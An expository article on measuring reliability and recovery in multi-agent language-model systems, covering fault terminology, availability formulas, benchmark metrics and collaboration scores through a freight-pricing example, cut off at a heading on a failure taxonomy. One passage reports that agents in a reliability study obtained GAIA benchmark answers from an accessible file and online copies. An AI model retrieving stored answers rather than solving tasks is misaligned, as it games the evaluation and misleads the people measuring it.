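# Measuring Reliability and Recovery in Multi-Agent Systems Built on Language Models

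## How multi-agent systems work and what engineers mean by dependability

A large language model is a program that has learned, from huge amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is such a model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a calculation, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a job and exchange messages, often under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others.

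Engineers developed the idea of dependability for telephone exchanges, aircraft and data centres, long before agents built on language models existed. It means the ability to deliver a service that users can justifiably trust. Most of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which came out of more than twenty years of committee work on defining terms such as "fault" and "failure". Designers of agent systems have mostly focused on other qualities. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 106 papers and found that designers paid most attention to functional suitability, which is roughly whether the product does what it should.

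### One job, step by step

Suppose a furniture maker's dispatcher wants to send 40 pallets from Rotterdam to Oslo within five days, and asks a small agent system which of three carriers is cheapest. The system has an orchestrator, a researcher that looks things up, and a checker that goes over the researcher's work. All three can read and write a shared memory, which is just a file. They have two tools, a search tool that returns web pages and a calculator. On Monday morning the run goes like this:

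| Time | Component | Event | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:58 | Orchestrator | Writes a plan into shared memory and asks the researcher for prices and delivery times | Memory entry, message |
| 08:59 | Researcher | Calls the search tool once for each carrier | Three tool calls |
| 09:00 | Search tool | Returns three pages | Three tool results |
| 09:00 | Researcher | Notes the findings: Carrier A €61 a pallet, four days; B €66, three days; C €58, eight days | Memory entry |
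| 09:01 | Orchestrator | Asks the checker to review the figures | Message |
| 09:02 | Checker | Multiplies each price by 40 on the calculator and approves the totals | Tool calls, tool results, message |
| 09:03 | Orchestrator | Recommends Carrier A, at €2,440 | Reply to the dispatcher |

The trace is the right-hand column, in order and with its timestamps. Anyone who later wants to know what happened has to work from it. It contains evidence but no judgment of whether the answer is correct. Every line above looks fine, even though the answer is wrong.

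Real systems are built in much the same way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory, because the model's input is limited to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the plan could otherwise be cut from it. The lead agent then creates subagents, each of which searches the web on its own, evaluates the results and returns its findings. Giving agents separate roles, as in the freight example, was the most common of the 16 design patterns that Cai and colleagues found.

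### From fault to failure

Carrier A raised its price to €74 a pallet last week. The search tool keeps copies of pages to save time, but the programmer who set it up forgot to give the copies an expiry date. The researcher therefore got last month's price list. At the new price the bill comes to €2,960. Carrier B would have charged €2,640, so the dispatcher loses €320.

What, exactly, went wrong, and when? Everyday speech has a handful of interchangeable words for this. Avižienis and colleagues use three, and keep them apart:

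- A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Here it happens at 09:03, when the recommendation reaches the dispatcher.
- An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. The €61 is an error. It first appears in a tool result at 09:00, moves into shared memory, and turns into a second error when the checker multiplies it by 40.
- A *fault* is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. Here it is the missing expiry date. The fault was dormant for as long as the stored pages happened to be current, and became active when the researcher asked for one that was not.

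Nothing warned the dispatcher, which makes this a silent failure. (Avižienis and colleagues would say "unsignaled"; in their vocabulary a "silent" system is one that delivers nothing at all.)

An error does not always cause a failure. If the stale price had belonged to Carrier C, it would have done no harm, because the five-day deadline ruled C out anyway. The checker could also have prevented the failure by looking up the current price and correcting the entry. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures even when faults are present, typically by detecting errors and recovering from them, as in the second case. Engineers measure how well a fault-tolerance mechanism works by its *coverage*, the probability that it succeeds given that the error has occurred. The checker in this example has high coverage for arithmetic errors but none for stale prices.

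Giving the checker access to the search tool would not help much, since it would receive the same stored page. Redundancy protects a system only to the extent that the redundant parts fail independently. Avižienis and colleagues explain that two identical hardware channels can compensate for each other's random component failures, but both contain the same reproducible design mistakes, and tolerating those takes separate designs. The same concern applies directly to a checker and a researcher that run on the same language model.

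What counts as a failure also depends on where you draw the system's boundary. *An Introduction to Dependability* (Patterson, 2002) gives the example of a disk that cannot read one of its sectors. This is a failure of the disk but only a fault in the disk array, which can reconstruct the data from its other disks, so the operating system gets no error. Similarly, if the search tool's job was to deliver current pages, it failed at 09:00, but the system as a whole did not fail until 09:03. So two researchers can count failures correctly in the same traces and get different totals, because one who counts every wrong message between agents will find far more than one who counts only wrong final answers.

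Correct service must also do what the system is *for*, which may differ from what somebody wrote down. If the pallets needed refrigeration and the dispatcher forgot to mention it, a recommendation could satisfy the request exactly as written and still be a failure, with the fault in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures therefore "can be subjective and disputable". Such disputes are likely to be common when a system takes its instructions in ordinary English.

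### The attributes of dependability

Dependability is an umbrella term. Of the attributes under it, four matter most for agent systems:

- *Reliability* is the continuity of correct service, or how long the freight system keeps giving right answers before it gives a wrong one.
- *Availability* is readiness for correct service, or how likely the system is to be working properly at the moment the dispatcher turns to it.
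- *Maintainability* is the ease with which people can modify and repair the system, for instance by finding the missing expiry date and adding it.
- *Safety* is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings, a standard that a €320 overcharge does not threaten and a misdirected shipment of medicines might.

These can pull against each other. A system that stops work at the slightest doubt may be very safe and hardly ever available.

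All systems fail sometimes, so "can justifiably be trusted" needs some kind of threshold. Avižienis and colleagues offer a second definition, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The user decides what is acceptable. Checking a system against that threshold requires measuring how often it fails and how long its outages last, since length is part of what makes a failure severe.

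### MTTR, MTBF and availability

Think of the system's life as alternating stretches of correct service and outage. It runs correctly for a time U₁, is down for a time D₁, runs correctly for U₂, and so on. An outage here includes any period of *incorrect* service, so a system that is busily handing out wrong prices is down. After n rounds, the share of time in which the service was correct is

(U₁ + … + Uₙ) / (U₁ + … + Uₙ + D₁ + … + Dₙ).

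Dividing top and bottom by n turns each sum into an average. The average of the U's is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average of the D's is the mean time to recovery (MTTR), and the share becomes

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

Over a long enough run, availability settles to a fixed value if average uptime and average downtime do, whether failures come at regular intervals or in bursts. The ratio must be calculated from those averages, not separately for each round and then averaged. A system that is up for nine hours and down for one, then up for one and down for one, has been available for 10 hours out of 12, or 83%. Averaging the availabilities of the two rounds (90% and 50%) gives 70%, which is too low because it gives the two-hour round as much weight as the ten-hour round.

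Unfortunately "MTBF" has two meanings in current use, and the formula above is right for only one of them. In the first, MTBF counts correct running time only, from a recovery to the next failure. That is the sense in Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the second, the clock runs from one failure to the next, with the repair included. Patterson follows this convention, so he needs another name for the running time, mean time to failure (MTTF), and writes availability as MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR). In terms of the failure-to-failure MTBF, the same quantity is

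availability = (MTBF − MTTR) / MTBF.

The standards bodies have not resolved this ambiguity. Electropedia's *time between failures* (2015) includes down time, so within that vocabulary only the word "operating" distinguishes the two meanings. A technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, which a drilling-industry glossary reproduces (IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time Between Failures*), keeps the failure-to-failure meaning, says the other is "not at all the same", and calls the situation "very confusing".

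The mix-up makes little difference for a web server that is up for 99 hours and down for 1. Putting the failure-to-failure figure of 100 hours into the first formula gives 99.01% instead of the correct 99%. The error is much larger for a system that spends as long recovering as it does working. With one hour of each, the formula gives 67% instead of 50%. Agents that go off task for long stretches are closer to the second case, so the convention is worth checking for them.

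The starting point for measuring recovery time needs the same care. Suppose the freight system keeps recommending Carrier A until Thursday at 09:00, when the invoice arrives and somebody notices, and an engineer fixes the search tool by 10:00. Recovery took 73 hours counted from the onset of the error, but only one hour counted from detection. People call both measurements MTTR, and some vendors use the same abbreviation for mean time to *respond*, which need not involve fixing anything. Anyone who adapts MTTR to agents, as in the proposed metric MTTR-A, has to choose which starting point to use.

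Patterson acknowledges that the arithmetic is still simplified because it allows for only two states, working and interrupted, when a service can also be partly working. The freight system's prices for B and C were correct throughout, so somebody has to decide whether it was "down" from Monday to Thursday before calculating any averages.

### Two systems with the same availability

A system that always runs for 99 hours and is then down for an hour has the same availability, 99%, as one that always runs for 99 seconds and is then down for a second.

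The second system is better for a person with a quick question, who can simply ask again. A request is slightly more likely to fail there, but the person will barely notice, whereas anyone who arrives during the first system's outage waits half an hour on average. A job that needs 30 uninterrupted minutes succeeds about 98.5% of the time on the first system but never on the second, because the second never runs correctly for more than 99 seconds at a stretch. The second system becomes a good choice again if it can save the job's progress and resume, because the interruptions then add only about 18 seconds to the half hour.

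Much of the classical literature favors fast recovery. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) describes work on Mercury, a ground station that communicates with satellites as they pass overhead, about four times a day for some 15 minutes each. An hour's outage can lose all the data from a pass, while an outage of a few seconds usually loses only a little. The paper also points out that cutting recovery time tenfold improves availability exactly as much as making failures ten times rarer, and that recovery time is far easier to measure because it doesn't require waiting months for the next failure. *Modeling of user perceived webserver availability* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2003) uses a mathematical model of people using websites to reach a similar conclusion, that at equal availability, faster recovery improves users' satisfaction more than rarer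 failures do.

This preference may not carry over to agents, because it depends on how much work each failure destroys. Candea and colleagues note that internet services have an advantage here, since they handle large numbers of short tasks and lose very little work in each failure. An agent system two hours into a research job could lose all of that work. Unless it saves its progress somewhere trustworthy, frequent brief failures may be worse for it than rarer, longer ones.

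### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults in a running system and observe the effects. This is faster than waiting for faults to occur on their own, and the investigator knows when the trouble began. The technique dates from the 1970s, when it was used to test fault-tolerant hardware, and later spread to software. Avižienis and colleagues say it can be used to verify that fault-tolerance mechanisms work and to estimate their coverage. It is particularly well suited to testing recovery code, which rarely runs in normal operation but has to work when it does.

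In the Mercury experiments, Candea and colleagues measured recovery time with a simple procedure. They killed one component at a time with an operating-system command, recorded the time, and waited for the component to log that it was ready again. They did this 100 times for each component. In the original design, where any failure meant restarting the whole station, recovery took 24.75 seconds on average. Restarting only the failed component took between 5.59 and 20.93 seconds, depending on the component. These figures include the time the system took to detect the failure, since the clock started when the component was killed.

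Engineers could test the freight system in a similar way by inserting an outdated page into the search results and seeing whether the checker flags it. But a dead process is easy to notice, and Candea and colleagues assumed for their analysis that the monitoring software could detect every failure and that a restart would cure it. A monitor that watches for crashes would miss a stale price, and a restarted researcher agent would fetch the same page from the search tool again.

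## Why task scores and collaboration scores do not measure dependability

Most published figures about agent systems are task scores: the share of benchmark tasks that a system completes, or the average grade its results receive. Task scores are useful for choosing between systems, but they are weak evidence about how often a system goes wrong in service, how soon anyone notices, and how long the trouble lasts. The argument for this has three premises:

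1. A benchmark score averages over separate episodes.
2. Each episode starts from a clean state, with tools that work.
3. The score does not record when an error arose or how long it lasted.

If all three premises are true, two systems with the same score can differ greatly in dependability. The score leaves out damage that carries over from one job to the next, behavior when a tool breaks, and problems that arise and are resolved during a run. For some benchmarks, one or more of the premises is only partly true, so each benchmark needs checking.

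### Checking the premises

*MAC-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle interdependent tasks with shared resources, closely fits the first two premises. Its 48 test tasks come from business operations and software engineering. It runs each combination of system, language model and task for one episode of at most two hours, in a freshly reset environment with identical instructions and tool access.

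The reset is fair to the systems, but it hides how long an error lasts. Suppose the freight system writes a wrong price into shared memory about once in every 100 requests, and every later answer depends on that price. In a benchmark the reset wipes the memory, so each mistake makes only one answer wrong and the system scores 99%. In service the wrong price stays in memory. If a person corrects it after 30 wrong answers, the system gives on average 99 right answers and then 30 wrong ones, so its availability, counted in requests, is 99 / (99 + 30), or 77%. If the checker agent catches the price after one wrong answer, availability is 99%, yet the benchmark score is the same in both cases.

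Not every benchmark starts from a blank slate. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, put teams of agents through six scenarios. One is Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. Zhu and Du's team prepared 100 saved games, so that agents can take over in the middle and inherit whatever mistakes have already happened. In another scenario, five agents examine a database with a performance problem and have to name the cause. The agents' own tools still work, though, so this is like testing a doctor with a sick patient rather than testing a sick doctor. The score also depends only on the final diagnosis, however long it took. (The agents may name two of five possible causes, so blind guessing would be right about 40% of the time. The five models scored between 28.5% and 53%.)

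In the Minecraft scenario, by contrast, agents build a structure from a description, and the designers put all the blocks in a nearby container, limited the area where the agents could move, and removed hostile creatures so that nothing would interrupt the work. These choices make sense for measuring building skill, but a dependability test would need to include interruptions.

Almost none of these scores record when an error occurs or when it is corrected. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and the run succeeds if the final database matches the correct one. An agent that books the wrong flight, notices and corrects it can therefore get the same score as one that made no mistakes. *T1-Bench* (2026) is stricter and requires the conversation to include every tool call in the reference solution, with the right parameters and outputs.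 But it allows extra calls, so a run with a wrong call followed by the right one can still pass. A separate precision score, the share of the agent's calls that match the reference, would show that an error occurred but not when.

Part of the explanation is historical. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists nine benchmarks for multi-agent systems, seven of which come from work on single agents. Meiklejohn points out that a score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, leaves out what happened when one of the agents got stuck. The traces may well contain that information, but somebody has to read them and mark where each error began and ended.

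### Two systems that both score 90%

Benchmark designers have done most about the first premise, by running each task several times. Two measures have become common, with confusingly similar names:

- *pass@k* ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks.
- *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, again averaged over the tasks.

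Programmers use pass@k for code generation, where they can run tests on k candidate programs and keep one that works. A customer-service agent usually gets one try per customer and has to be right every time, which is why *τ-bench* introduced pass^k.

Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks. System A has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. System B always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other 10. Both have a task score of 90%.

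| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |
| pass^3 divided by pass@1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

System A has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task. For System B, the chance is 1 on 90 of the tasks and 0 on the rest, which averages to 90%. The ratio in the fourth row comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages. It divides by pass@1, the ordinary task score, to separate consistency from skill.

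Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For System A, outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64.

An investigator has to estimate these true values from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds c times in n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 64%, which is slightly too high. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which is 100% here because any two of the five runs include a success.

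Outcome consistency has no such correction, so five runs make a system look steadier than it is. System A would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, because a system that succeeds five times by luck looks the same as one that always succeeds. A system with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20 instead of 0.

For users who bring a random mix of the 100 tasks, Systems A and B are equally dependable on the first attempt, because each fails on one request in ten. They differ when a user retries a failed task. A second attempt works nine times out of ten with System A and never with System B, but System B's operator can find the ten tasks it always fails and send them to a person. System A is better if there is an easy and trustworthy way to check results. Otherwise, System B is probably better, provided that somebody can recognize the ten tasks in advance.

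The choice therefore depends on what happens after a failure, which neither pass@k nor pass^k measures. Both treat attempts as independent, with the same starting point. They therefore leave out how a failure in the second attempt can spoil the third in a system with shared memory.

### Twelve reliability metrics, none of them a recovery time

The broadest attempt so far to measure agent reliability separately from accuracy is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical industries define reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They then turned these into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

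| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task succeed or fail alike |
| Consistency | Trajectory (distribution) | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory (sequence) | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| Consistency | Resource | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with injected tool faults, as a share of normal accuracy |
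| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and field names, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
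| Predictability | Brier score | How small the squared gap is between stated confidence and the result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

An overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that is harmless 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would still score well.

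They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as a single agent, so the results do not cover teams. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench, limited to 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

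Every task ran five times, with temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, altered data formats, or tool calls that had a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the traces for rule violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, and overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and hardly any on GAIA. The dimensions did not move together:

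- Calibration improved noticeably, though most models remained badly overconfident on the airline tasks.
- Safety improved too. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation that remained.
- Fault and environment robustness were already close to the maximum for most models.
- Prompt robustness varied widely, and the newest models improved on it only modestly.
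- Outcome consistency stayed low.
- Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. These models had become better at estimating their overall success rate without becoming better at knowing which tasks they would fail.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

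In late November 2026, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for this work, still listed the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the findings may not hold for models released since May.

The dashboard also describes two repairs to the study. The original formula for outcome consistency scored a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, and the team corrected it after four readers spotted the mistake. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers, in one case from a file in an accessible folder and in others from copies of the benchmark online. Accuracy in such runs partly reflects the agent's ability to find the published or stored answers.

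The fault test comes closest to measuring recovery, but it is easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, software between the agent and the tool handles most faults. It makes up to three attempts to get past each one, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Only about 2% of tool calls therefore reach the agent as failures, which may help explain why eight of the 15 models have a perfect 1.00 for fault robustness on the dashboard. Nine-tenths of the injected faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits and broken connections, which are easy to notice, and none is a believable but outdated price, which would be harder to notice.

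None of the twelve metrics measures recovery time. Resource consistency uses timing, but it measures how much the duration of successful runs varies, so it cannot distinguish a long recovery from any other cause of a slow run.

Rabanser and colleagues excluded availability and maintainability, including mean time to repair, arguing that these depend on the infrastructure that serves the model rather than on the agent's behavior. That reasoning suits a server crash but works less well for the freight system, where the servers ran perfectly from Monday to Thursday and the outage would have been far shorter if the checker had questioned the date on the price list. Their research agenda does list recovery from saved states and the spread of errors between agents as open problems.

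### Would a good enough model make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, can truthfully claim complete confidence, and needs no recovery. One could therefore object that researchers should work only on capability and let reliability follow.

Rabanser and colleagues answer that the objection holds only as accuracy approaches 100%. Current models are well short of that on realistic tasks, and the researchers expect them to remain so because the field keeps designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below that level, two models with equal accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can study and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model can also do well on a benchmark's exact wording and badly on a paraphrase.

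The dashboard gives mixed evidence for the claim that accuracy and reliability are separate. Two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7% have the same overall reliability, 0.76, and the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks only third for reliability. But across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is very high, at about 0.92.

Much of the overlap between the overall reliability score and accuracy comes from the Brier score, which is used to measure predictability. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier-based score exactly equal to its accuracy, so the metric partly measures accuracy again. Predictability has a correlation of about 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The overall score therefore makes reliability look more redundant than it is, and the component scores are a better guide to whether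 reliability is a separate quality.

The objection is strongest for a fixed and fairly easy job. If System A's chance of success on each attempt rose from 90% to 99%, its pass^5 would rise from 59% to 95% and its outcome consistency from 0.64 to 0.96. Pointing to future, harder benchmarks does not answer the objection here, because a company that only wants freight quotes has no use for harder tasks.

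But the objection holds only if accuracy is near-perfect under all conditions, including broken tools and stale data, and a score from a clean environment cannot establish that. Even at 99% accuracy, a system that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail on ten of them, and those failures might last a minute or a week. More capable agents may well recover faster too, but accuracy doesn't measure recovery speed, so it has to be measured separately.

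### Scores for collaboration

Other researchers have gone beyond task scores and graded how well the agents work together. Collaboration scores seem closer to a measure of dependability, since a team that communicates well should catch more mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues use a language model to grade collaboration. It reads the messages between the agents and grades communication on a five-point scale, with 0 if there were no messages. It also grades planning, which covers how the agents organized the work, kept to their roles and adapted their strategies. Zhu and colleagues average the two grades to get the coordination score, then multiply it by 20 to put it on a scale up to 100.

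Separately, they divide each task into milestones, and a language model watches the run, notes which milestones the team reaches and records which agents contributed. With N agents and M milestones, if agent j contributed to nⱼ of them, the team's score is

KPI = (n₁ + … + n_N) / (N × M).

If one agent is responsible for each milestone, a team of three that reaches all four milestones has a KPI of only 4 / (3 × 4), or 33%. With seven agents, it would be 14%. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of agents from one to seven on research tasks, the KPI fell. They attributed this to the growing complexity of collaboration, but some of the fall may come from the formula itself. The KPI also leaves out timing, which is more relevant to dependability. The detector follows the run as it unfolds, so it could be used to measure how long a team was stuck between two milestones, but the KPI keeps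 only the totals.

The coordination score is also a poor guide to task performance. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.00, but a task score of 0.21 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini had the best task score, 33.60, with a coordination score of 61.50. The same model ranked first on both measures in only two of the six scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf. In the database and coding scenarios, the model with the best task score had the lowest coordination score.

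The grades themselves are open to some doubt. Zhu and colleagues checked them against human judges, but only on 60 Werewolf tasks. They say the human and machine communication grades differ by at most 0.38 points, yet their results include a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini, which received 3.61 from people and 3.00 from the language model. That gap is large relative to the 1.32-point range of the five models' human grades.

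Still, communication matters for recovery. In one Werewolf game, the Seer, a villager who can secretly check other players' identities, found a werewolf on the first night. The agent playing the Seer said nothing, to avoid becoming a target, and the villagers lost. A grade for communication could detect that one agent had found the problem and not told the team.

*GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the structure of the conversation instead of using a language model to grade it. It represents each run as a graph in which the agents are points and an arrow from one agent to another means that the second can use the first one's output. It then computes two numbers from the graph.

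The information diversity score measures how different the agents' contributions are. For each pair of connected agents, it averages the similarity of their responses in wording and in meaning, then subtracts the result from 1. The score is the average of these values over all connected pairs, with more weight for pairs that have more direct connections. A team whose agents all repeat one another scores near 0.

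The unnecessary path ratio is the share of paths through the graph that contribute little. A path counts as necessary if at least half of the agents along it gave the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a team in which every agent could talk to every other got 85.6% of the answers right with a ratio of 0.40. A team with optimized connections got 87.4% right with a ratio of 0.08. The main finding is that two teams with nearly equal task scores had very different amounts of apparently wasted conversation, which is a fair reason not to rely on task scores alone.

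For recovery, though, this ratio can be misleading. In a path of three agents, the first might make a mistake, the second repeat it and the third correct it. Only one agent in three was right, so the path counts as unnecessary, even though it corrected the answer. The ratio also requires the correct answer in advance, which nobody has when a system is in service. And diversity doesn't distinguish an agent that questions a wrong figure from an agent that invents one, because both make the responses less alike.

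Lee and colleagues instructed one of the four agents in each team to propose plausible but wrong solutions. Every run therefore included a deliberate fault, so they could have measured recovery. They report the accuracy of the final answers but not how long the other agents went along with the wrong solution before rejecting it.

Newer benchmarks have mostly put more weight on efficiency. *ForestBench* (2026) compares the graph of a run with reference graphs scored on a combination of correctness, simple structure and low token use. *MASBench* (2026) divides the task score by the number of tokens in the agents' messages, in thousands. Efficiency is worth measuring because messages cost money, but fault tolerance usually depends on some redundancy, and efficiency scores penalize a second opinion whenever the first was right.

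On Monday, the freight system's agents kept to their roles, exchanged short, clear messages, duplicated no work, and reached every milestone. A judge reading the conversation could reasonably give them high marks for communication and planning, even though they passed a wrong price from the search tool to the dispatcher in three minutes.

In a second team, the checker gets a live quote from the carrier's booking system and challenges the researcher if the two prices differ. Suppose the stored price is wrong in one job out of ten, and the first team uses 300 tokens of messages per job while the second uses 900. The first team then has a task score of 90 and the second has 100. By the *MASBench* formula, the first team's efficiency is 90 / 0.3 = 300 and the second's is 100 / 0.9 = 111. The first team is rated almost three times as efficient, even though it passes on every wrong price without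 flagging it.

*Beyond Task Success* comes nearer to what a dependability measure needs. It uses a cooperative cooking game, including kitchens in which either of two agents could do the whole job alone, and uses the trace to track what happened to the agents' requests to each other. Across three families of language models, high task success often occurred alongside redundant actions, requests answered late or not at all, and corrections by a verifier. The corrections are detected errors, and the late responses are delays that could be timed. A dependability measure would still need to define which of these events count as failures, and when each one starts and ends.

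## What counts as a failure when the system keeps running

A system that stops is easy to deal with, because somebody notices and the clock can start. Agent systems often go wrong while still producing output, and then people have to decide whether a failure has happened at all and when it began. Three cases differ in how visible they are:

- *A crash.* The search tool returns a server error, or the researcher agent's process dies, and no answer arrives.
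- *Degraded service.* The system still responds, but worse than usual. Perhaps the company hosting the researcher's model has switched to a smaller one, which misreads one price list in four instead of one in fifty.
- *A silent failure.* The answer is fluent, complete and wrong, like Monday's recommendation of Carrier A, and no alarm goes off.

Engineers call the second case a gray failure. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sustained decline from an agent's normal ability, so an occasional mistake by a healthy agent doesn't count. The mistake that lost the dispatcher €320 is still a failure under the other definition, which concerns the service delivered in one job rather than the health of an agent over many.

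Silent failures are common enough to matter. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents and found that 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate signal. For partially delivered messages, the figure was 76.2%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats silent failures as a family separate from those caused by bad design. But "silent" only means that a failure gave no signal, whatever its cause. The same missing expiry date would have set off an alarm at 09:02 if the checker had compared the date on the price list with Monday's date.

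In the freight case, detection latency, the time from onset to detection, made up 72 of the 73 hours that recovery took.

### A failure needs a specification

A failure is a departure from correct service, so identifying one requires some idea of what correct service would have been. This is fairly easy for a flight booking, because the right flight is either in the database or it isn't. Many agent tasks are less clear. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that had to program the word-guessing game Wordle and built it around a fixed list of words. A user might reasonably call that a failure, or might not have thought about the word list at all.

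A research report or a marketing plan is even harder to judge, because two competent readers can disagree about whether it is any good. Some outputs, such as a single forecast, can't be judged a failure on their own. If an agent says there is a 70% chance that Carrier A will raise its prices, and the prices stay the same, the forecast may still have been sound. Only a long series of forecasts can show that the agent's probabilities are wrong.

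Even a partial specification helps. The freight company could require that every price be less than a day old and link to its source, that delivery take five days or less, and that the total equal price times quantity. Breaking any of these rules is a failure, though following them all doesn't prove the recommendation is right. The company should write the rules before the run, because anyone who writes them afterwards already knows the outcome.

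### "Reasoning drift" and "cognitive faults"

Researchers have coined terms for problems that appear in a model's text while all the servers are working. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) mentions "reasoning drift" as something a monitor can detect, and *MAS-FIRE* (2026) separates "cognitive errors" inside an agent from coordination failures. These problems do occur, but the terms need more precise definitions before the problems can be counted or timed.

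A "cognitive fault" is usually an error in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues, because the wrong inference is part of the system's state. Its cause may lie in the model's training, the prompt, or a truncated input. The term could usefully be narrowed to errors that first appear in a model's output even though its inputs were correct. It would then cover a case where the researcher received a price of €74 and wrote down €47, but not the €61, which the researcher copied accurately.

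The term "drift" conflates how far a system's behavior has moved with whether that behavior is wrong. The distance can be measured; the drift detector in MTTR-A, for instance, compares a similarity score with a threshold. Whether that distance is a problem depends on the system's specification.

An agent can have a good reason to change its plan. If the researcher agent discovers that Carrier A has closed its Rotterdam depot, abandons the planned comparison and looks for a fourth carrier, its text will be far from the plan even though it is doing its job well. Leaving a plan is a failure only if the user made the plan part of the job, for example by approving a fixed list of carriers. Solomon and colleagues' detector has a related problem because it learns what normal runs look like. Replacing a tool can change normal behavior so much that the operator has to retrain the detector.

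Agents that agree on a falsehood cause the opposite problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team whose members estimated probabilities and criticized one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, a pipeline of agents settled on a confident estimate because later agents never checked whether earlier ones had found substantial evidence. The first team was closest to the truth while its members still disagreed, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would have sounded before the failure began and stopped once the team was wrong. Agreement therefore can't be the criterion for correct operation, and the onset of failure is better placed at the moment when the team adopted the false estimate as its working answer.

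The last hard case is a right answer reached without the required tool. Suppose the search tool times out and the researcher quotes €66 for Carrier B from the model's training data, and the price happens to be correct. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that tasks based on general knowledge often survive broken tools, and that grading rubrics can fail to distinguish a sensible fallback from a failure to use tools. (MCP is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) Answering from memory is fine for the capital of Norway, but a dispatcher needs a price that the carrier will honor today, so a price from memory is an error even when it is correct. Benchmarks differ on this case too. *τ-bench* would pass the run if the final database were correct, while *T1-Bench* would fail it for the missing call.

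### MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures

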